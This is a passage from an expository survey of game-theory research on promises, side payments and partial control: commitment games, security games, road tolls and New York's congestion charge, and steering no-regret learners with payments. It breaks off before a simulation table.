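The same power can also destroy any amount of welfare. Here is a game in which it does so without any payment:

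| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 100 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is dominant for player 1, so player 2 chooses Left, and their payoffs total 101. To rule out Top, player 1 now promises to pay player 2 a sum of 2 whenever player 1 chooses it. This penalty makes Bottom dominant for player 1, and player 2 responds with Right. Player 1's payoff rises from 1 to 2, but the total falls from 101 to 3. Replacing the 100 with a larger number can make this loss arbitrarily large.

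### When every player can make promises

If one player can exploit the others with promises, it might seem fairer to let everybody make them. Economists have reason to expect this to work well, because Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will agree on an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. If my action costs you 3 and earns me 2, you can pay me to stop.

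Jackson and Wilkie tested this reasoning on a game with two stages. In the first, all players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay one another amounts that depend on how everyone plays. In the second, they play the game with the resulting payoffs. The players have no private information, and contracts cost nothing.

In one example, players choose whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second adds 3 more for each.

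| | Contribute | Do not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Do not contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes the better choice for both and the two payments cancel out, as Coase would predict. But these promises are not an equilibrium of the first stage, because the row player can do better by promising to pay the column player slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including the row player's own.

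If both contribute, the row player now receives 2 and pays slightly more than 2. If only the column player contributes, the row player receives 4 and pays slightly more than 1, which leaves almost 3. The row player therefore stops contributing. The column player still contributes, because the payment just covers the loss of 1. The row player's payoff has risen from 2 to almost 3, but the total has fallen from 4 to 3. In every equilibrium of this two-stage game, the players choose their promises at random and the outcome is inefficient.

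Jackson and Wilkie explain such failures with the solo payoff, the most a player could secure if nobody else could make promises. They proved that an equilibrium of a two-player game survives the addition of promises if and only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff. If it does, the players can simply promise nothing. If it gives a player less, that player can cancel the other's promises by promising to return whatever the other has promised, and then add the promises that would be best if the other could make none.

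In the public-good game, each player's solo payoff is 3, but no outcome gives both players 3 because the highest total is 4. In Anderson and his co-authors' prisoners' dilemma, each player's solo payoff is 6, and mutual cooperation gives each player 7. Jackson and Wilkie's full condition also accounts for the promises needed to make cooperation an equilibrium, since it was not one to begin with. Cooperation meets this condition because each player can promise to pay the other 2 if only the other cooperates. A lone defector then gets 7 instead of 9, the same as from mutual cooperation, and neither player can get more than 7 by making different promises. So the promises that let player 1 exploit player 2 can support full cooperation when both players can make them, although mutual defection also remains an equilibrium after these promises.

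Promises can also destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players already had:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without promises, the players can settle on Middle and Centre for a total of 4. But the row player can commit to Top by promising to pay the column player a large sum if the row player chooses Middle or Bottom, and can add a tiny payment to the column player for choosing Left. That gives the row player almost 3. The column player can likewise commit to Right and offer the row player a tiny payment for choosing Bottom. Both solo payoffs are therefore 3, and because they add up to more than 4, the efficient equilibrium does not survive. In the coordination game with A and B, the solo payoffs are 2, so the good equilibrium survives and the bad one does not.

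The results also depend on how firms compete. Promises allow two firms to share the monopoly profit if they compete on price, but not if they compete on quantity. Sharing it is efficient for the firms but bad for their customers. To see why it fails under quantity competition, suppose the market price is 10 minus total output and production costs nothing. The monopoly profit is 25. A firm that alone could make promises could commit to producing 6 units and pay its rival 4 to produce nothing, for a profit of 20. Each firm would therefore need at least 20 of the monopoly profit, but 25 is not enough to give both that much.

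### Why a third player helps

With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie found that every equilibrium survives. The players can also reach any outcome that is at least as good for each of them as some equilibrium.

The number of players matters because a promise is harder to cancel with three players than with two. Suppose player 1 rules out one of its own actions by promising to pay each other player a large sum M if it takes that action. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the penalty by promising to return the M, and loses nothing. If there are two, either of them would have to return 2M to cancel the penalty while receiving only M, so the penalty holds.

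Two players can add a third who has no actions and no stake in the game, and who holds their money like an escrow agent. This considerably weakens the negative result for two players, since people who make large contracts often have access to a bank or a lawyer. But the positive result assumes that players change their promises one at a time. If all but one of them can change their promises together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the outcome again resembles the two-player case.

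Two people who sign an efficient contract may each still want to add a promise that undermines it, so the contract may have to forbid further promises. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that institutions such as bonding agents and limits on contracts may exist for this reason.

Players can also commit to actions instead of payments. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet let each player choose a commitment that depends on the other's. In the public-good game, both players could choose "I contribute if you make this same commitment, and otherwise I do not", and each would get 2. A player who made any other commitment would lose the partner's contribution and get at most 0, so neither could exploit the other as the row player did with payments.

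Such commitments make the efficient outcome possible but do not guarantee it. If one player refuses to contribute, the other does best to refuse as well, so it is still an equilibrium for neither to contribute. The players could also commit to a joint lottery in which they both contribute only half the time. The theorem covers every payoff that the two players could reach together and that gives each at least what they could secure alone, including many inefficient ones. Xiong (2019) contrasts this with a commitment protocol that can always achieve efficiency. A designer who builds the commitment devices may therefore achieve more than one who only makes them available.

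### Committing to a strategy as well as to payments

A company decides both what it will do and what it will pay its employees, and a government sets policies and subsidies. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) study a player, the leader, who can publicly commit to a strategy and to payments before the others choose. They give an example in which the leader needs both kinds of commitment.

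| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |

Top is dominant for the leader, so without commitments the follower chooses Middle and the leader gets 0. The leader would like the follower to choose Right, which requires payments because Left is at least as good as Right for the follower in both rows. But if the leader always chooses Top, it must pay the follower 2 to choose Right, which is as much as the leader gains.

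The leader can reduce this cost by committing to choose Bottom a third of the time, which makes Middle risky. Promising the follower 1 for Right when the leader chooses Top is then enough. The follower expects 2/3 from each of the three actions, and a tiny extra payment would make Right strictly best. The leader gets −1 a third of the time and 2 − 1 = 1 otherwise, or 1/3 on average. The follower's payoff falls from 2 to 2/3, so the total falls from 2 to 1. As in the game where almost all of a total of 101 was destroyed, the leader gains less than the follower loses.

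Sauerberg and Oesterheld also worked out how hard it is to find the best commitment. "Fast" in the table means fast relative to the size of the payoff matrix.

| Situation | Leader commits to one action | Leader commits to a mix |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | Fast | Fast |
| Two followers, who then play the equilibrium that is best for the leader | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Two followers, who make their own commitments in turn | Fast | NP-hard |
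| Any number of followers, who receive private recommendations | Fast | Fast |
| One follower with private preferences | Hard | Hard |
| One follower, with the leader's own preferences still uncertain | NP-hard | Fast |

If there is one follower and the leader plays a single action, the leader can apply the price formula to each cell and compare the results. If the leader can mix actions, it can find the best combination of mix and payment by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Gupta and Schewe had already proved this case.

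With two followers who play an ordinary game, the problem is NP-hard even if the leader has only one action and nothing to gain from payments, because finding the followers' best equilibrium is hard. This difficulty disappears if the leader can send private recommendations, because the followers then play a correlated equilibrium. A single linear program finds the recommendations and payments together, and the leader needs to pay each player only for following their own recommendation.

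These results bear on public commitment and correlated equilibrium, two cases that Brill and his co-authors suggested studying. Choosing payments is easy with one follower or with private recommendations. The results don't settle whether filling in open cells is also easy, because a leader who can add any amount to the followers' payoffs has much more freedom than a designer who has to pick from a fixed list.

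When two followers commit in turn, the leader's best plan may contain a threat. Suppose the leader wants player 2 to choose a certain action, and promises that if player 2 chooses anything else, player 3 will receive an enormous sum for doing whatever hurts player 2 most. Player 2 then complies, and the leader never has to pay player 3. As with the police commander, the harm comes from an unpaid promise, but here the promise is aimed at player 2, although player 3 would receive the money.

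A follower's private preferences make the problem hard because the leader's payments work like prices. Suppose the leader earns 100 if the follower takes any of several actions, each of which costs the follower 100 minus some private value. If the leader pays the follower 70 for one of them, the leader keeps 30 and the follower gets the private value minus 30, so the leader has in effect sold the follower an item for 30. Finding the best payments therefore includes the problem of pricing several items for a buyer who wants only one, which researchers had strong reasons to believe is hard. The proof of hardness needs an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

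### Changing what an attacker wants

Security games combine both kinds of commitment with a hostile opponent. A defender commits to guarding each target with some probability, and an attacker observes these probabilities and picks a target. If a target is guarded with probability c, the attacker expects cP + (1 − c)R from attacking it, where R is the reward for success and P is the penalty for getting caught. In the model of Shi and colleagues, the defender can also change R and P within a budget.

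The method considers each target in turn and supposes that the attacker will choose it. The defender then makes that target more attractive and the others less so, which lets the defender put more guards on it without driving the attacker elsewhere. After finding the best plan for each target, the defender picks the best of these plans.

How hard this is depends on the budget. If each change has its own limit, as when a national authority sets a range of fines and local agencies choose within it, the defender can set each payoff at one of its limits. The chosen target gets the highest allowed reward and the mildest penalty, and every other target gets the lowest reward and the harshest penalty. This leaves an ordinary security game, which is fast to solve.

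A budget for the total amount of change makes the problem harder, because the defender has to choose both the payoffs and the probabilities that multiply them. Shi and colleagues limit the changes to multiples of a small unit, such as whole dollars, and use a mixed-integer program. Smaller units bring the result closer to the optimum. The program skips any target that cannot lead to a better plan than the best found so far, and it handled hundreds of targets in a few minutes. If the budget is small and all changes count equally against it, the defender never needs to change the payoffs of more than two targets.

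A limit on the number of targets altered can produce extreme solutions. In one of their examples, a defender with one guard can set the penalty at two of three targets to any level:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, if the guard catches the attacker** | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| **Defender, if the attack succeeds** | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Attacker, if the attack succeeds** | 1 | 10 | 1 |
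| **Attacker, if caught** | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Without changes, the guard spends 57% of the time at target 2 and splits the rest equally between the other two. The attacker is indifferent between the targets and, by the model's convention, attacks target 1, which gives the defender −0.57. The best plan is to set very large penalties at targets 1 and 2, so that even a tiny chance of being caught there keeps the attacker away. The guard can then stay at target 3 almost all the time, and the defender gets nearly 10. If the guard spends 1% of the time at each of the other targets, penalties of about 1,100 at target 1 and 2,000 at target 2 are enough to give the defender 9.6.

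This result holds only if the attacker has to attack something. At target 3, the attacker almost always gets caught and loses nearly 10, so a poacher would stay at home instead. The penalties would still protect the targets, but the defender would not collect the 10 for catching someone.

The example also shows why the defender should not choose the changes one by one. The best single change is to abolish the penalty at target 2. The attacker is then willing to go there even if the guard is present 94% of the time, and the defender's payoff rises to 0.29. But the best second change then raises it only to 0.48. Shi and colleagues give a fast method that finds the best combination. In their tests on random games, choosing changes one at a time often led to significant losses.

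Simple plans did much better when the budget limited the total amount of change. Using the whole budget on a single target came within about 0.4% of the best result on average. These tests compare ways of choosing the changes, not a defender who changes payoffs with one who only moves guards, so the gain from changing payoffs in a typical game is still unmeasured.

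## What happens when only some roads can be tolled?

Roads are the best-developed practical case of partial control, since few cities can toll every street. In the standard model, which John Wardrop introduced in 1952, each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and picks the route that is best for them given what everyone else does. Much the same reasoning applies to data networks. *On Mechanism Design Without Payments for Throughput Maximization*, by Moscibroda and Schmid, describes how to spread users across channels by promising payments that never have to be made.

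The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads connect the same two places. Road A always takes 1 unit of time, and road B takes x units when a share x of the drivers use it. B is never slower than A, so everyone takes B and the average travel time is 1. If half of the drivers took A instead, their trip would take no longer, and the other half would arrive in half the time. The average would fall to 3/4, the lowest possible.

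Suppose a city charges a toll of t on B, measured in the same units as travel time. Drivers use B until x + t = 1, so the share on B is 1 − t and the total travel time is 1 − t + t². This total excludes the toll because the city can spend the money.

| What the city can do | Share on B | Total travel cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Toll B, up to a cap of 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.8125 |
| Toll B without a cap (best toll 1/2) | 1/2 | 0.75 |
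| Toll A only | 1 | 1 |
| Subsidise A (best subsidy 1/2) | 1/2 | 0.75 |

A toll on A is useless because nobody uses A. A city that can price only A therefore has to pay people to use it. Capping the toll on B at half of the best toll still brings three quarters of the possible gain, because the first drivers to leave B do so when it is most crowded and therefore do the most good.

The toll and the subsidy produce the same traffic but divide the gain differently. With a toll of 1/2 on B, every driver still bears a cost of 1, either in time alone or in time plus the toll, so the whole gain is the city's revenue of 1/4. If the city wastes that revenue, nobody benefits from the toll. With the subsidy, every driver bears a cost of only 1/2, and the city pays 1/4. *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing* (2013) notes that choosing tolls becomes NP-hard, even with linear delays,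 once tolls count as a cost to society.

### Pricing every road

A driver who joins a busy road slows down everyone else on it. If x drivers use the road and each bears a cost of c(x), one more driver raises each of their costs by c′(x), for a total harm of x·c′(x). A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for this harm, calculated at the best traffic pattern. On B, c′ is 1 and the best x is 1/2, so the toll is 1/2. On A, extra drivers do no harm, so the toll is 0.

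In the best traffic pattern, moving a driver to another route cannot lower the total cost. So for every driver, the cost of the current route plus the harm done to others on it is no higher than the same sum for any other route. When tolls make drivers pay for that harm, each driver compares these sums, so nobody wants to switch. The harm and the tolls can be calculated for each road separately and added up along a route, so the argument holds on any network, with any number of starting points and destinations, as Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik point out in *Taxing Subnetworks*.

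The city also has to know how much drivers mind paying. Suppose it sets B's toll equal to the traffic on B, which is right if drivers treat a unit of toll like a unit of time. If they all mind tolls half as much, they use B until x + x/2 = 1, so two thirds of them take it. If they all mind tolls twice as much, one third take it. Total travel time is 0.78 in both cases, about 3.7% above the best possible.

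This is also the worst outcome in a larger class of cases. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021) gives a formula for a city's maximum loss when it knows only the range of drivers' sensitivities to tolls and scales its marginal-cost tolls to that range. If the most sensitive drivers mind tolls four times as much as the least sensitive, the loss is at most 3.7%. With a hundredfold range it is at most 22%, compared with 33% without tolls.

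The formula applies to parallel roads, which all run between the same two places. Brown and Marden (2019) proved in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* that if drivers' sensitivities to tolls vary enough and the city does not know them, any rule that computes each road's toll from conditions on that road and reduces congestion on one network must increase it on another. For parallel roads, a generalised form of marginal-cost tolls never increases congestion.

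### When the other road has to stay free

In Pigou's example the number of drivers is fixed, but in reality some people stay at home when driving costs more. Verhoef, Nijkamp and Rietveld worked out in 1996 what a city should charge on one road when a parallel road must stay free and the number of drivers can vary.

Call the toll road T and the free road U, and let h be the harm that each driver does to the others on a road. People make a trip on T as long as it is worth at least the travel cost plus the toll τ. Someone who is just willing to make the trip therefore values it at τ more than its travel cost. If that person stops driving on T, society loses τ and gains h_T. But the emptier free road left by drivers who stay at home would soon fill up, and some of the drivers who leave T simply move to U. Let s be the number of drivers that U gains for each one that T loses. Each of them values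 the trip at exactly its travel cost on U, since U has no toll, so each adds a net harm of h_U. The toll is right when a small change no longer helps, which gives

τ = h_T − s·h_U.

If everyone has to travel, s is 1. If a higher toll only makes people give up their trips, s is 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary marginal-cost toll.

Suppose that each road costs a driver $1 for every thousand drivers on it. The driver who values the trip most would pay $11 for it, and the amount drivers would pay falls by $1 with each further thousand. Half of the drivers who leave T then switch to U. The net benefit below is the value of all trips minus all travel costs.

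| Tolls | Drivers on T | Drivers on U | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,667 | 3,667 | $26,889 |
| $1 on T | 3,000 | 4,000 | $27,500 |
| $2.20 on T | 2,200 | 4,400 | $26,620 |
| $2.75 on both | 2,750 | 2,750 | $30,250 |

The best toll on T alone is $1, which is the $3 of harm each driver does on T minus half of the $4 each driver does on U. It brings less than a fifth of the gain that tolls on both roads would. The toll of $2.20 follows the marginal-cost rule, because it equals the harm each driver on T does there at that toll. But it leaves people worse off than no toll would, because it pushes too many of them onto U, which is free and already too full.

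Tolling only some roads is a case of the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. The best outcome usually requires meeting several conditions at once, such as drivers paying for the harm they cause on every road. If one condition can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and it may be worse than meeting fewer of them.

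There is also no simple rule for whether the toll should be above or below the harm on the toll road. In Pigou's example with only A open to pricing, h_A is 0, s is 1 and h_B is 1/2 at the best pattern, so the formula gives −1/2, the subsidy in the earlier table. But if drivers use the free road to reach the toll road, a toll that keeps them at home reduces traffic on both. In that case s is negative, and the toll should exceed the harm on the toll road to cover some of the harm on the free road too.

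### Which tolls can a city compute?

*Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (2018) describes two practical drawbacks of marginal-cost tolls, which are that the city may need a toll on every road and that some of the tolls may be very large. Researchers have therefore looked for the best tolls when the city can charge only on certain roads, or only up to a limit on each. The first problem is a special case of the second, because a road that can't be tolled has a limit of zero.

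Hoefer and colleagues found a fast method for setting the best tolls on parallel roads when only some can be tolled and travel times rise linearly with traffic. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard on general networks, even with linear travel times and only two groups of drivers, each with its own starting point and destination. *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games* (Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer, 2010) extends the method for parallel roads to nonzero caps on tolls.

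| The city's problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Tolls on any road, of any size | Fast on every network |
| Tolls on given roads only, parallel roads with linear costs | Fast |
| Tolls capped on each road, parallel roads with linear costs | Fast |
| Tolls on given roads only, general network, two groups of drivers | NP-hard |
| The best traffic pattern with as few toll roads as possible | NP-hard, even to come within 13% of the smallest number |

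The last problem becomes easy again on networks built from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side.

Harks, Kleinert, Klimm and Möhring (2015) found that even on parallel roads, when only a fixed subset can be tolled, total travel time is not a convex function of the tolls. A series of small improvements may therefore not lead to the best tolls. Pigou's example shows a mild form of this problem. As the toll on B rises from 0 to 1, total travel time falls from 1 to 0.75 and then climbs back to 1. At tolls above 1, B is empty and the total stays at 1, so a city that started with a toll of 2 would see no effect from small changes.

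How much of the possible gain is lost to a cap depends on how sharply the road's cost rises with traffic. If B costs x¹⁰ instead of x, its cost stays near zero until the road is nearly full. Without a toll, everyone still takes B and the total is still 1. The best split of traffic now has a total of 0.28, but reaching it requires a toll of 10/11. With a cap of 1/4, the total is 0.76, so the city gets about a third of the possible gain, compared with three quarters when B costs x. Bonifaci and colleagues proved bounds that show the same effect for all networks with polynomial costs. Capped tolls can bring the total much closer to the optimum, provided that the caps are not too strict on roads with high powers such as x¹⁰. The bounds are tight even for networks of parallel roads.

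Sometimes companies own the roads and set the tolls, and the authority can only cap them. A company that owned B would earn t(1 − t) if A were free, and would choose a toll of 1/2, the same as the city. But if a rival owns A and charges for it too, the companies charge 2/3 on B and 1/3 on A. Two thirds of the drivers then use B, the total travel cost is 0.78, and every driver bears a cost of 4/3 including tolls. Capping A's toll at 0 restores the best pattern. A single cap for both roads would only make congestion worse, because it would lower the toll on B, the congested road. It therefore matters whether the authority can set a different cap for each road, as it can in some of the models that *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* reviews.

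### Controlling some of the traffic

A city might control some of the cars instead of some of the tolls, for example by running its own fleet or making an agreement with a large taxi company. The city chooses routes for those cars, and the remaining drivers then choose their own. Researchers call this Stackelberg routing, after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves before the others.

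In Pigou's example, a city that controls a quarter of the cars sends them all along A. The rest take B, and the total travel time is 1/4 + (3/4)² = 0.8125, the same as with a toll of 1/4 on B. Controlling a quarter of the cars and charging this toll give different totals when the travel time on B is x¹⁰ instead of x.

| | B costs x | B costs x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 1 | 1 |
| Toll on B capped at 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
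| A quarter of the cars sent along A | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Best possible | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Removing a few cars from the steep road, B, is enough to restore the flow, but a small toll removes hardly any. Once a few drivers leave, B becomes so fast that the toll no longer deters anyone.

Controlling cars can also fail where a small toll works. If B costs 2x, drivers split equally between the roads without any intervention, and the total cost is 1. If the city sends a quarter of the cars along A, other drivers move from A to B, and the split stays equal. The city has no effect until it controls more than half of the traffic. By contrast, a toll of 1/4 on B lowers the total to 0.91 because it changes the relative cost of the roads for every driver.

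On parallel roads, if total travel time without control is at most ρ times the best possible, a city that controls a share α of the traffic can guarantee a total at most α + (1 − α)ρ times the best. When travel times are linear in traffic, ρ is 4/3, so controlling a quarter of the cars guarantees a total at most 25% above the best, instead of 33%. The controlled drivers have the slower trips, though. In Pigou's example, that quarter of the drivers all spend 1 on the slow road so that everyone else can spend 3/4.

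### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, drivers have paid to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The toll for a car is $9 a day at peak times and $2.25 overnight. Tolls did not change on roads outside the zone or on two highways along its edges. The driver of a private car that stays inside the zone all day pays nothing.

Theory does not settle whether such a scheme increases or reduces traffic on the roads outside the zone. Drivers might use those roads to avoid the zone, or they might give up trips that used them on the way in. In a survey before the launch, 90% of economists expected much less congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure about the roads just outside it.

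Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, measured both effects with speeds from Google Maps. Traffic in other American cities also sped up in early 2025, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. They therefore compared New York with a "synthetic" New York, a weighted mix of other cities chosen to track New York's traffic before the toll. The method assumes that nothing else happened in New York alone at the same time. The toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%, and speeds outside the zone rose too, especially on roads that many drivers use to reach it.

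*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, the March 2025 version of the same paper, covers only the first two months and puts the increase in speed inside the zone at 15%, so its figures may be somewhat high. But it shows most clearly how the effect spread. Outside the zone, speeds rose by 16% on stretches of road where more than 80% of passing cars had been on trips into the zone before the toll began, and by 4% where that share was below 20%. This is the pattern to expect if people gave up trips, and the opposite of what diversion would produce. In the formula for τ, s therefore appears to be negative in New York, which would make the best toll for the zone higher than the harm that drivers do inside it.

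Some places did less well than the average. Speeds on roads within the Bronx fell by 2.5%, although trips from the Bronx into the zone became faster. Results in other cities are also mixed. The paper cites research showing that London's charge reduced traffic on free roads leading to the centre, while in Milan traffic grew on roads that bypassed the charged area.

How much a road speeds up when traffic thins depends on the steepness of its congestion curve. On two routes into Manhattan, the Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel, traffic thinned by a similar amount, but speeds rose by 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, because it had been at a point on its curve where a few cars made a large difference.

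Most of the time savings went to drivers who pay no toll. According to Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs*, which reported on a later version of the study, drivers who paid saved a total of 83,000 hours a week, and drivers on other trips saved 461,000. Cook and colleagues valued the gains to drivers at at least $14.3 million a week, excluding any benefit from the revenue. The 461,000 figure is less certain because it multiplies a saving of about eight seconds per trip by an enormous number of trips. In the March version, the estimated effect on trips entirely outside the zone was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

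Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found little evidence that traffic had moved to the streets just outside the zone. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, they studied how quickly ambulances arrive. The fire department had changed its rules on which hospital to use at about the same time as the toll began, which would distort a simple comparison between the zone and the rest of the city. So they measured how the difference in response times between the two sides of the 60th Street boundary changed after the toll started. Response times improved inside the zone.

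The evidence on air quality is mixed. Cook and colleagues found little effect, but a study described in Harvey's *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (2025) found cleaner air throughout the metropolitan area.

The city's control is also partial because the toll depends on the type of vehicle. Passengers pay $0.75 for a taxi trip in the zone and $1.50 for a ride-hailing trip, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme unfair and relatively ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the zone's traffic and other vehicles are hardly affected. A taxi trip takes up about as much road as a private car trip, so the marginal-cost rule does not justify such a large discount.

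In November 2026 the toll was still $9. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects it, reported 15% less traffic than before (Nessen 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). The toll raised $500 million in its first year, and two suburban counties failed to stop it in July (Uebelacker 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*).

In March 2026, a judge ruled against the federal government's attempt to withdraw its approval. The government appealed in June, and *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) describes its argument that an agency may revoke such an approval whenever it changes its mind. A week after that article appeared, the government offered other large cities $100 million in grants that they can spend on their own charging schemes. New York plans to raise its toll to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

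## Can a designer steer agents that learn as they play?

When a toll begins, drivers try another route or another hour, compare the trip with earlier ones and adjust, rather than working out a new equilibrium on the first day. An equilibrium is a point where such adjustments could end. A designer who knows where the equilibria are still doesn't know whether the players will reach one, which one they will reach if there are several, or how much the designer will have to pay along the way.

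The stag hunt is a standard example. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives them 4 each, so a lone stag hunter gets 0.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to choose it. Hunters who start by choosing at random therefore do better with hare, which earns 3, than with stag, which earns an average of 2. As each shifts towards hare, stag becomes even less attractive to the other.

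### Learning without regret

Many researchers assume only that the players are no-regret learners. A player's regret is what the best single action would have earned over the rounds so far, minus what the player earned. Suppose a hunter chooses hare for five rounds and stag for the next five, while the partner chooses stag in every round except the last. The hunter earns 15 and then 16, for a total of 31. Hunting stag throughout would have earned 36, so the regret is 5, or 0.5 per round.

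A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by, whatever the other players do. With typical methods, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, total regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the limit on the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Having no regret is a weak requirement. Two hunters who have always chosen hare have no regret, because each would have got 0 by hunting stag alone. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) also point out in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* that the comparison holds the other players' past actions fixed, although those players might have reacted if the player had behaved differently.

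However, a designer can steer no-regret learners if it can make one action better than the others by a fixed margin in every round. Each round in which a player does something else then adds at least that margin to the player's regret, so the share of such rounds must shrink toward zero.

### Why the average payment can vanish

Suppose the designer promises slightly more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag is then better than hare whatever the other hunter does, and the payments stop once both hunt stag. Learners have to discover by experience that stag is better, so the designer pays for a while, whereas it would pay nothing in a single game whose players avoid dominated strategies from the start.

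A larger promise speeds up the learning. With a promise of 3.01, a hunter whose partner always chooses hare gains only 0.01 per round by switching to stag. With a promise of 4, the gain is 1 in every round. If each hunter's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, each has chosen hare at most 100 times. The designer pays 4 whenever exactly one of them chooses hare, so it pays at most 800 in total, or 0.08 per round. After a million rounds, the total is at most 8,000, but the average falls to at most 0.008 per round.

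*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, by Zhang, Farina and colleagues, proves that a similar scheme works for every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the designer pays each player who takes the target action a small bonus α, plus 1 more if any other player does not. The target action is then better than any other by at least α, whatever the other players do. Without the bonus, a player might be indifferent and never settle on the target.

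A larger bonus makes the players learn faster but costs more in every round. If the designer chooses the bonus to balance these effects, the average payment and the distance from the target both fall at least as fast as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Halving these bounds takes 16 times as many rounds.

No fixed total budget is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners. Suppose the designer has 100 to spend and wants two players to coordinate on B, but they are used to coordinating on A. After an initial period, the players choose A whenever it is still an equilibrium under the payments currently promised. Otherwise, they choose actions that make the designer pay more than 0.5. This can happen fewer than 200 times before the money runs out, so they eventually return to A for good. They give up only a limited amount this way, so their average regret still vanishes.

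These players seem designed to make steering difficult. Ordinary learners in the stag hunt may need only a fixed sum, because once each is more than 75% likely to hunt stag, they will keep moving towards it without help. A designer who knows how the players learn may therefore need to pay much less than one who knows only that their regret vanishes.

A designer who can only add rewards has to keep paying if the target is not an equilibrium, as with one-shot promises. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) studies designers who can also choose what information the players receive. It proves that in some games choosing the information is not enough, even combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero, so the designer has to keep paying a constant average amount.

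### When the designer sees only what happened

In a game with several moves, a designer may see the moves players made but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves that in this case, for any fixed cap on each payment, steering fails in some game.

The proof uses a game in which n hunters sometimes decide one after another, and the hunt ends as soon as someone chooses hare. If everyone is choosing hare, the designer wants to reward a hunter who chooses stag and whose successor then chooses hare. But in that situation a hunter can earn the reward only by going first. This is rare in a large group, so the reward has to be more than n/2, although no payoff in the game exceeds 1. Any other useful reward would also be owed when everybody hunts stag, so the designer would have to pay it forever.

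The designer can still succeed if the cap rises with the number of rounds, T. The guaranteed bound on the average payment then shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. Steering may be easier in practice. In most of the games that Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested, a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the learners exactly to the target.

Steering players to a mixed equilibrium can require private recommendations as well as payments. Suppose two players each gain 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they do not, and the designer wants both to choose at random. Vanishing payments cannot keep them randomizing, because they can always settle on one of the two matches. Adding private recommendations like those in the congestion game lets the designer steer players to both mixed and correlated equilibria.

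### Lowering payoffs as well as raising them

Ma and colleagues study a designer who can rewrite the whole payoff matrix before each round, within limits, and bears a cost only if the players reach a cell whose payoffs differ from the original. The designer can steer players to outcomes that are not equilibria, and the average cost per round approaches zero as play continues.

Their version of the prisoners' dilemma shows how. Each cell gives the two prisoners' losses, so lower numbers are better.

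| Losses | Original game | Redesigned game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay silent** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Only the second testifies** | 5, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Both testify** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In the redesigned game, each prisoner does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. The payoffs when both stay silent are unchanged, so the designer pays nothing once they reach that outcome. Al Capone could only add rewards, so he had to pay his robbers for their silence. A penalty for testifying alone achieves the same result, and the designer never has to impose it when both stay silent.

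In the simulations, each player used a standard no-regret method and saw only their own losses. The costs below are in each game's own units.

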